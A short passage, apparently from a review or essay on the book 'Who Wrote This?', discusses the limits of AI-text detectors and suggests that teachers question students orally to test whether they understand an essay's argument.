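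The limits also apply only to the evidence the detector receives, and a teacher can get more evidence by questioning the student. *Who Wrote This?* suggests that a teacher might ask why the student chose a particular example, or how the argument would change under a new assumption, and let each answer guide the next question. Nerves or poor spoken English can make an honest student do badly, and a student who has studied the chatbot's essay can do well. But such a conversation tests whether the student understands the argument, which may be what the teacher wanted to know.
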